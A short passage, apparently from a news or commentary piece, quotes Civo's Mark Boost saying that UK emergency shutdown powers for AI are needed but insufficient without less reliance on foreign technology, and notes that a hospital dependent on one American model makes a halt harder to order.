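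Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that emergency shutdown powers were a necessary safeguard but would solve only half the problem, because Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. Civo would benefit from that shift, but a hospital that depends on a single American model will still find a halt much harder to accept, and a minister will find it much harder to order one, than if the hospital had an alternative.
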